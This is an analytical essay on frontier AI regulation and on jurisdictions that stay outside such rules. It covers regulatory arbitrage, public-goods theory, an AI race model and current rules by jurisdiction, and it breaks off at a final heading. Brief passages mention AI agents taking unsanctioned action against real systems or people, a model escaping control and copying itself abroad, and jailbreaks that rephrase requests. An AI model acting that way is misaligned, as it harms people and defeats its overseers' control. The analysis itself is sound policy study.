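# Frontier AI rules and the jurisdictions that stay outside them

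## What does it mean for a jurisdiction to stay outside frontier AI rules?

Frontier AI rules are laws and international agreements about the most capable general-purpose AI models. They cover, for example, the tests a developer must run, the incidents it must report and the conditions under which it may release a model. Each government makes and enforces the rules within its own territory, but the models are built by a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and used almost everywhere. A common objection is that the rules fail for everyone if one country declines to take part, because developers can move there, undercut competitors who comply, or use it as a base to release a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

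Saying that a jurisdiction stays outside frontier AI rules makes several claims at once, some about law and some about engineering, and one can be true while another is false. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to make and enforce law, such as a country, a US state, or the European Union. A non-participant is a jurisdiction that does not adopt, or does not enforce, a safety rule that others apply to frontier models. The term is relative to a particular rule, so the same country can take part in an agreement on reporting accidents and stay out of one on testing.

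### How developers make a frontier model, and where a rule can apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have based it on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP) or chips. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

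The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is built. The developer collects and cleans enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from the data and stores them in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. The developer builds software around it (a chat window, web access, filters), tests it along the way, releases it, and continues to monitor and update it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

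A government can attach a rule at any of these points. It can restrict the sale of chips, or make data centre owners check who their customers are. Those checks matter because remote access lets people use chips in someone else's data centre over a network without owning or importing them. A government can also require developers to give notice of training runs above some size, test finished models for dangerous capabilities, or meet conditions before release. And it can regulate use. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists twenty mechanisms for governing models while they run and rates sixteen as workable for a jurisdiction acting alone. A regulator could simply order seven of those sixteen, including identity checks on customers, filters on outputs, limits on request rates, and an off-switch.

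According to *Beyond Training*, a domestic regulator has power over deployers and users inside its territory but not over those outside it, and it binds a foreign provider only when that provider sells into the territory or operates there. Rules based on training compute also have a technical weakness. Developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make training compute thresholds a poorer guide to what a model can do.

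### Closed and open-weight models

Users of a closed model send requests to a service that the developer controls and never see the weights, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Some developers let customers adjust a closed model, and some attach licence conditions to a downloadable one, but the important question for regulation is whether the developer still controls the weights.

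Three kinds of safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as help making a pathogen more transmissible. They add filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. They also control access by checking who customers are and closing the accounts of those who misuse the service. These safeguards can fail even on a closed model, since users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. But the developer of a closed model can see an attack, fix the weakness for every user at once, and withdraw the model if necessary.

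Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, and the developer can't cut them off by closing an account. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse some requests, which further training can remove. Bengio and colleagues say that release is irreversible, because a hosting site can take down its own copy, which will deter casual users, but can't delete the copies people have already made. They also say that open weights let researchers examine a model closely, and let people who could never afford to train one adapt it to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own computers. So a government that permits open release may have good reasons. How dangerous a release is depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open-weight ones, which Bengio and colleagues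 put at less than a year.

### Four ways of staying outside

Suppose country A has a rule in force that bans releasing AI models without safeguards against biological misuse, and country B does not. B could have ended up without the rule in several ways.

B's government may have considered the rule, or a treaty containing it, and refused to sign, perhaps because it doubts the risk or does not want foreigners setting terms for its industry. The refusal is at least public, so A knows B's position.

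In another case, B has signed the rules but does not enforce them. The law exists, but no agency has the staff to test a model or the power to stop a release. Outsiders will find this harder to detect than a refusal to sign, because they have to check budgets, inspectors and penalties as well as the statute. A related and much more common case is guidance that was never meant to be binding. In a working paper with data to 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues reviewed the provisions of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

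B may also regulate AI heavily, but for other purposes. A government can require licences for chatbots, restrict what they say about politics and punish companies that break the rules, and still have no rule about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Such laws are not evidence that a country covers catastrophic risk. Among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions dealt with how people use a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had a binding requirement that developers evaluate their models.

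Finally, B may deliberately offer light rules to attract business. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the companies that rent out compute, predicts that some states will do this, particularly those sceptical of AI risks. It compares them with Ireland, which attracted multinational companies with a low corporate tax. Lancieri argues more generally in *AI regulation* that governments and companies both use regulation strategically to protect their interests.

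A would have to treat these four versions of B differently. A country that lacks inspectors may welcome help training them. One that already licenses chatbots has an agency that could take on another task. A country that uses lax rules to attract business is harder to win over, because it benefits when A's rules are stricter. A would have to offer it something or threaten to take something away.

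### Arbitrage and independent development

Suppose a dangerous model does appear in B. It matters a great deal who built it.

One possibility is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where an activity takes place, or which company carries it out, so that a stricter rule does not apply. A developer from A might move its laboratory to B. It might also leave its staff where they are and have a subsidiary in B release the model, or keep a training run just under a legal threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the EU's AI Act, covers the relocation of developers and systems and the gaming of definitions and compute thresholds. The problem is measured by leakage, the share of a regulated activity that moves to non-participants because of the rule.

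The other possibility is independent development, where B's own developers reach the same capability and would have done so even if A had never passed a law. Leakage is zero in this case because nobody moved, but the model still exists.

A can counter arbitrage fairly directly by applying its rule to sales rather than to the place of development. It can make market access, meaning permission to sell in A, conditional on following the rule, and a company that has moved to B will usually still want customers in A. A can also make the rule cheaper to comply with, so that fewer companies leave. Neither step does much about a developer in B that relies on its home market or releases its weights for free. To address that, A needs an agreement with B, some control over the chips B's developers use, or better defences at home. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating these models,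 already called for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, a precaution that helps wherever the model was developed.

The two are easy to confuse in political argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against loosening rules, reports a warning from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage would drive development to places with minimal oversight. It also cites David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who argued after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that President Biden's executive order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. OpenAI's warning is about companies leaving, so one could test it by counting departures. Sacks's point would stand even if no company left. Repealing the American order did not take R1 out of circulation, but it could change how fast American companies moved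 in comparison.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is an in-between case. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a cheap way to acquire advanced capabilities, even from closed models, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger system. A developer in jurisdiction B that distils a model from jurisdiction A has not relocated, but it could not have got so far so cheaply without that model. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

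In their passage on cross-border governance, Bengio and colleagues define arbitrage narrowly, as companies relocating to avoid stricter rules. They list it among four problems that they think are harder for countries to handle without strong international coordination. The others are harms that fall on people in another country, governments' uneven capacity to regulate, and national standards so incompatible that they split markets or weaken safety measures. Independent development in B falls under the harms that cross borders. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) says that AI developers might move when they find safety audits too burdensome, and compares them to merchants who docked further along the coast to escape a king's tax. So far this is only a plausible mechanism, and neither source gives a count of companies that have moved.

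The list of four problems comes from Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), who used it in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* to sort nine areas of AI policy. They found strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, the oversight of compute providers and the labelling of where content comes from. The benefits were lower or mixed for areas including data privacy, bias and the distribution of chips. Coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, long negotiations between governments with different goals, fewer chances to test different rules, and less room to adapt rules to local conditions. They do not say where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, since their report makes no policy recommendations.

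### The claim in four premises

B's absence defeats A's rule only if all of the following are true:

1. Some jurisdiction does not impose the rule.
2. Developers can build frontier capability there.
3. Their products, or the harms those products cause, cross borders.
4. The other jurisdictions cannot keep them out.

The first premise is true by construction in the invented example, and in the real world it is nearly always true of some jurisdiction, so it is a weak reason for alarm by itself. Most countries have no rule on biological safeguards and no prospect of building a model that would need one.

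Far fewer jurisdictions meet the second premise. Bengio and colleagues cite a count of notable AI models from 2024 in which the United States accounted for 64.5 percent and China for 24.2 percent. Using outside estimates of training compute, Schwab and colleagues found that none of the developers based in their twenty jurisdictions, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. If B is a small country with few chips and engineers, its lack of a rule has no effect until someone brings in chips and engineers or B's developers rent compute abroad.

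For the third, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harm is built into the way companies supply AI, while liability law remains tied to territory. Its argument rests on comparisons with nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and pollution. An epidemic that starts in B will spread beyond it, so the biological case hardly needs these comparisons.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what A is trying to keep out. If B's developer sells a closed service, A can forbid it to take customers in A and order local companies to block it, and most people will not bother to get around the block. If the developer posts the weights, A can pressure hosting sites within its reach, but it cannot find every copy. If someone in B uses the model there to make a pathogen, no AI product enters A, so A's power over its own market does not help. A would have to rely on disease surveillance,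 vaccines, and perhaps a DNA company checking an order carefully.

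## Why can one absent jurisdiction undo what the others achieve?

Protection from a dangerous model is a public good, as are vaccines and disease surveillance. One country can enjoy these goods without leaving less for the others, and nobody can withhold them from a country that did not help to pay. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to the rest, which economists call free-riding. A state can deal with free-riding inside its borders through taxes and penalties. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that nobody has that power over countries, so they supply global public goods only if they choose to. How much harm one free-rider does depends on how the countries' contributions combine.

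### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up. If the first country contributes x₁, the second x₂ and so on, everyone gets X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, because it doesn't matter where a tonne of emissions is cut. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Everyone gets the smallest contribution, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), under the weakest-link rule and the largest, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), under the best-shot rule.

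Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. The knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because researchers in the United States worked it out with money from an American charity and the whole world uses the result. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) places global public goods on a spectrum from those that need every country to those that need only one, according to Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009). Cornes (2007) also treats weakest link and best shot as the extremes of a range. Near the weakest-link end are weaker-link goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones also help.

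Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, a country that cuts its contribution lowers the total to its own level, so it can't free-ride, and countries come closer to supplying as much as they should. This result is more hopeful than what people usually mean when they compare safety to a chain, which is that one absent country makes everyone else's effort pointless. The shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for someone else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute in turn and, as the theory predicts, found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot.

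The history of smallpox supports this, up to a point. The last country with the disease had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating. Barrett puts the benefits of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, for a one-off cost of about $100 million in outside help, a return of $459 per dollar. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, because a weakest-link good gets supplied only if every country wants it and can afford its share. Some poor countries could not afford theirs, and donors gave little beyond what the World Health Organization's members had voted to require.

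### Which kind of good is AI safety?

Whether one absent jurisdiction can undo what the others achieve depends on the danger. Suppose a model could help a novice make a pandemic pathogen. If nine jurisdictions keep such models behind safeguards and the tenth lets a developer post one for download, people in all ten can use it. Safety is then a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone is only as safe as the laxest jurisdiction allows. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, because a pathogen released anywhere endangers every country. But he expects governments to spend too little on prevention, since each receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and cannot rely on the others to stop an attack. He expects them to spend more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

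That is more pessimistic than Hirshleifer's result, probably because of differences in what governments can see and what they can do alone. Inspectors could see and count smallpox cases, but a government may not learn that its neighbour's safeguards were poor until after an attack. A stockpile also protects its owner whatever the neighbour does. Pandemic defence includes a best-shot good as well, because one country can develop a vaccine for everyone. Early reporting of outbreaks is another weakest-link good. China kept the SARS outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. China broke no reporting duty, because international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

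Each criminal group that gets a cyber tool for finding and exploiting software flaws can attack more targets, so nine jurisdictions that keep the tool from their criminals prevent some attacks even if a tenth does nothing. The sum rule therefore fits fairly well as long as access to the tool stays limited. Once a developer in the tenth jurisdiction posts a version for download, criminals in the other nine can use it too, and protection from these attacks becomes closer to a weakest-link good. By contrast, whoever first finds a flaw and publishes the repair supplies it to the whole world, although every computer owner still has to install it.

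Finally, a developer might lose control of its system and be unable to stop or correct it. If the system could copy itself to machines abroad, one such accident would be enough to harm everyone. Otherwise, most of the damage might stay local. The weakest-link label is a little misleading here, because nobody knows in advance where the accident will happen. Each developer adds some risk, and the combined risk is close to the sum of their individual risks.

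Methods for keeping control of such a system are closer to a best-shot good. The research project AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to a possible superintelligence and classed the technical problems as a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid. It put leaders' temptation to capture the benefits for their own country under "mutual restraint", the category for goods that countries supply by not doing something. One laboratory could solve the technical problem for everybody, but a developer in the tenth jurisdiction would still have to use the solution, and might not if it were slow or expensive.

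### Ten jurisdictions: an invented example

In a made-up example, ten jurisdictions each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 percent.

Suppose nine of ten jurisdictions adopt a rule that cuts the risk from each to 0.1 percent, while the risk from the tenth stays at 1 percent. If the risks are independent, the total falls to 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.99) = 1.9 percent, and the tenth jurisdiction accounts for about half of it.

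Next, suppose the rule causes half of the nine's AI development to move to the tenth. The risk in each of the nine drops to 0.05 percent. The tenth gains four and a half jurisdictions' worth of activity, at 1 percent risk for each, so its risk rises to 5.5 percent. The total risk is 1 − (0.9995⁹ × 0.945) = 5.9 percent.

| Situation | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total per year | Total over ten years |
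|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Nine adopt it, nobody moves | 0.1% | 1% | 1.9% | 17% |
| Nine adopt it, half their activity moves | 0.05% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 46% |
| All ten adopt it | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

If no activity moves, nine jurisdictions remove four-fifths of the risk without the tenth's cooperation. Leakage reduces that gain. Each 10 percent of their activity that moves to the tenth jurisdiction adds about 0.8 percentage points to the total yearly risk, and if all of it moved, the risk would return to roughly 10 percent. Whether real companies respond to safety rules in this way is a separate, empirical question.

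Once the nine have each cut their risk to 0.1 percent, persuading the tenth to adopt the existing rule would bring the total down to 1.0 percent, the same total as if the nine cut their risk to zero. At that stage, money may be better spent on diplomacy than on more inspections.

All this depends on three assumptions. The first is that the risks are independent. If every developer used the same flawed method, and the flaw would appear everywhere in the same year, the total risk would be 1 percent both before and after the rule, because the tenth developer would go on using the method. The other nine would achieve nothing, and the chain comparison would be literally true.

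The example also gives every jurisdiction the same starting risk, although the United States and China host most frontier developers. If the absent jurisdiction hosted half of all activity from the start, the total risk with the other nine complying would be about 5.5 percent, even before any company moved.

Risk rises in proportion to activity, so a laboratory that moves outside the rules is as dangerous as it would have been at home without a rule. It could be more dangerous if it left its experienced safety staff behind. If the relocated work were twice as risky, moving half of the work would raise the total risk to 10.4 percent, leaving the world worse off than with no rule at all.

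### Why countries stay out of an agreement that would help them

The tenth jurisdiction may stay out even though a global catastrophe would harm it too. Game theorists describe its position as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by holding back, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all contributed. Barrett (1999) calls decentralisation "fatal to the collective good" when countries play this game only once. If they deal with one another repeatedly, a country that holds back today can suffer for it later.

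No court can force countries to keep such an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing: each member must prefer staying in to leaving, given how the others will respond. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force, a threat to punish a country that leaves must be severe enough that the country would rather cooperate, and credible, meaning that the others would be better off carrying it out than not. Between two countries this can work. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and Canada stops, the United States has good reason to stop too. With many members, the remaining ones would mostly hurt themselves by abandoning the effort, and the country that left knows this. When the United States refused to take part in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the other signatories went ahead with it.

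Another example with invented numbers shows how this limits membership. Ten countries can each adopt a rule. A country that adopts it loses 1, and each of the ten, including the adopter, gains 0.4. No country adopts the rule alone, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.4. If all ten adopted it, each would gain 4 and lose 1, for a combined net gain of 30.

A treaty with three members is stable because none of them gains by leaving. Each member pays 1 and receives 1.2. If one left, the other two would each receive only 0.8 for a cost of 1, so they would drop the rule and the one that left would get nothing. With four members, each makes a profit of 0.6, but any one of them could leave and receive 1.2 for free, because the other three would still keep the rule. Membership therefore stops at three, and the treaty yields a profit of 9 out of a possible 30.

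Now suppose each adoption is worth only 0.15 to each country. Full membership would yield a profit of 5, but the treaty holds with seven members and yields 3.5. In general, if each adoption is worth b, membership settles at the smallest whole number above 1/b. The treaty with more at stake attracts fewer members because a small group finds it worth continuing alone, and the other countries can rely on them to do so.

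Countries outside an agreement can also undo some of what it achieves. Barrett describes how countries that cut pollution raise costs for their own industry, which gives polluters abroad an advantage and lets them increase their output. He calls this trade leakage, and it penalises whoever acts first. Stricter terms also make staying out more attractive. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, which draws lessons from older international regimes, lists the difficulty of combining strict rules with wide participation as an argument against a central AI organisation.

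The game needs adjusting before it can be applied to frontier AI. It assumes that contributions add up, but with a weakest-link good, a country that holds out also deprives itself of the benefit, so all ten countries may join. For weaker-link goods, *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that self-enforcing arrangements can make some countries better off, and none worse off, than if each acted alone. The game also treats all ten countries as equals, whereas an agreement about frontier models needs restraint mainly from the few countries that host the developers. The fewer they are, the more the problem resembles that of the Great Lakes.

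Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover things that many people do not want, such as a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning. Similarly, a government that thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated gets nothing it values from a safety rule, so it isn't free-riding when it stays out, and a threat to abandon the rule would not worry it. The others could pay it to join, or show it evidence that changes its mind.

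### A race between developers

In the ten-jurisdiction example, the danger comes only from what the tenth's own developers do, but an absent jurisdiction may also make everyone else less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how that could happen.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than skipping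 precautions.

When n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its level of precautions, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. More teams mean fewer precautions because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

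Disaster becomes more likely when teams have information about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, a weak team knows that it must take risks to win. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
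|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally increase the risk, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The ranking of the two kinds of information can also change, since public capabilities can be safer than private ones if both μ and e are low.

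The model contains no governments, but its scoring rule gives a rough idea of how much a one-sided law would disadvantage the team it covers. Suppose the law holds one team to full precautions while its only rival, based abroad, takes half the precautions. If μ, which reflects how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions, is 0.5, the rival always wins. If μ is 5, the rival wins about 60 percent of the time. So an absent jurisdiction puts the most pressure on the others when skipping precautions makes developers much faster and skill matters little.

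The model may not apply well to actual companies. It assumes a race with one winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter. Real developers sell competing products at the same time, so the company in second place still has customers, and the leader can lose some of its customers after an accident. Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they left out, including uncertain information, enmity that differs between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds step by step. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the reasoning about who gains from cutting corners is useful.

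In the model, information means knowing how strong each competitor is, so the finding about information is not a reason to withhold test results or accident reports. A report on how a safeguard failed gives developers a different kind of information, which they could use to make the next one safer. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

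### Where one absence does little harm

Much of AI policy has nothing to do with catastrophes. Suppose B does nothing about software that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity. Applicants in B suffer, but A's rule protects applicants in A just as well, as long as A enforces it against tools that employers use there. A's government can therefore act without waiting for other governments.

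*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* sorts policy areas by four factors, each of which corresponds to a different problem in the theory and calls for a different response. Cross-border externalities are the public-goods problem itself, and an agreement on them needs enforcement. Regulatory arbitrage is leakage, so its size depends on how easily developers can move. Uneven governance capacity resembles the problem faced by the smallpox campaign, where some countries needed money and expertise more than persuasion.

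Interoperability is the easiest of the four. It is like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Barrett notes that Sweden switched sides in 1967 to match its neighbours, without anyone having to enforce the decision. A government that wants its companies' test reports to be accepted abroad has a similar reason to adopt a common format.

The paper's ranking partly follows this logic. Bias mitigation and data privacy, where much of the harm falls on people in the country that tolerates it, rank below model evaluations and incident monitoring. In its summary of *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, recommends national rules or lighter international coordination for the lower-benefit areas. But the ranking is about how much states would gain by coordinating, and a rule can still be useful without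 coordination even when that gain is large. In the invented example, the nine jurisdictions had already removed most of the risk without the tenth, although they would gain a lot from its participation.

An absent jurisdiction also matters less if its developers are far behind. Anomaly makes the same point about climate policy, noting that Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that other countries can slow climate change without them. If the tenth jurisdiction's risk were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the total with nine complying would be about 0.9 percent, and the tenth would account for about a hundredth of it. Most countries without a rule on frontier models are in this position, at least until developers move there.

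A developer that is behind can still become dangerous later, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help someone make a pathogen, a developer two years behind will reach that level two years later, when it may no longer count as a frontier developer. The nine jurisdictions' rule gives them time until then, but the benefit depends on whether they use that time to develop vaccines and repair software.

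## Which jurisdictions are outside today, and what do they regulate anyway?

The most important jurisdictions outside the rules are the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Neither has a national law that makes developers test for catastrophic risks. Among the jurisdictions in the table, only the European Union required such tests as of December 2026.

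| Jurisdiction | What binds frontier developers | What is voluntary | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports | A code of practice for showing compliance | Approval before release |
| US federal government | Occasional orders to single companies | Testing before release, the White House accord | A safety statute |
| California | A published safety framework, incident reports | Anything beyond the developer's own framework | Power to stop a release |
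| New York | Similar duties from January 2027 | – | Duties in force this year |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Access for government testers | A duty to give that access |
| China | Rules on content and data, registration of technology exports | Frameworks on extreme risks | A duty to test for them |
| United Arab Emirates | No duty to evaluate models | A framework by the company G42 | Government power over models |
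| Other middle powers | Mostly rules about use | Guidance, evaluation bodies | A duty to evaluate models |

### The European Union and the American states

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can fine them from August 2026. They can show compliance by following a code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it must show compliance in another way, but the Act still applies to it.

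Whether a law covers Chinese developers depends on its compute threshold. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had an estimate above 10²⁶. A Chinese model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a systemic-risk model under EU rules if its developer offered it in the EU, but would not count as a frontier model under California law.

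California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, so they largely choose the standard. They must also report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting window of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security institute. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois had laws in force by early 2026 on AI in hiring and on AI systems that offer therapy. Those laws regulate how AI is used and would apply in the same way to a weak model.

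### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Since then the United States has built a voluntary system. An executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to design a framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. GCSP notes that the order concentrates on cybersecurity and expressly rejects mandatory licensing. A bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, would define the most powerful systems by a compute threshold close to California's, but it was still a discussion draft in June.

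On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), but it is not legally binding, so a company that dropped its auditor would break no law. The accord could still change what companies do, because the signatories include most of the leading American developers.

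The US government can also act against a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 model, as Shivam (2026) recounts in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Such an order is binding, but officials issue it after they have taken an interest in a particular model, so other developers can't read it in advance to learn what they must do.

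### Who signed in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. About sixty countries signed, including China. Vice-President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

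The statement created no obligations and barely covered catastrophic risk, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to who regulates what. China signed it without requiring its developers to test for such risks. Britain refused to sign it but runs one of the most active government testing programmes. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Schwab and colleagues cite these disclosures as a reason to ask whether developers should have separate legal duties for the model itself. However, the institute depends on developers agreeing to give it access, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no frontier AI bill.

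### Twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer

Britain is one of the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues surveyed. The others are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They did not accept news reports or summaries as evidence. If a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas they were mapping, they recorded a confirmed absence. An outside expert reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

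Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in every area, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five had more than one in each. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the bodies responsible for these instruments received their mandates before general-purpose models became a concern. Most of the duties fall on companies that deploy or buy AI, or on firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. For example, a bank in one of these countries may have to report a serious failure of an AI system it uses, while the company that trained the model has no duty to report anything.

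The survey's percentages are an imperfect measure. They count provisions, so if a government has one strong statute and publishes a lot of guidance, its rules will look mostly non-binding. France and Germany appear separately even though EU law already applies in both. The survey leaves out defence and national security, where a government might hold unpublished powers over a dangerous model. The researchers also chose countries partly by which languages they could read. These limits give little reason to doubt that binding evaluation duties are lacking outside the EU.

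Some jurisdictions are moving towards such duties. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI Framework Act singles out high-performance systems, with about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in their sample. GCSP says that Brazil has passed a law, but Schwab and colleagues, who relied on primary texts, describe it as still legislating.

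The best-known frontier AI framework in the Gulf belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that increases its scrutiny of a model as the model's capabilities cross set thresholds. GCSP counts this as the UAE publishing a framework, although it is a company policy that G42 can rewrite. Saudi Arabia consulted in 2025 on a draft law that would let some data centres on its soil operate under a foreign country's law and partly outside Saudi rules.

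### What China requires of its developers

China, the country people most often name as one that would stay out, regulates AI more heavily than most. Its 2023 measures on generative AI hold providers responsible for illegal content and require any service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they place few limits on a model that a company posts only for foreigners to download.

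China has guidance on catastrophic risk. A framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release. A standards committee's framework and a laboratory's own policy carry no legal penalty, although GCSP writes that the Chinese frameworks "require" testing and rapid incident reports.

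### The draft export catalogue

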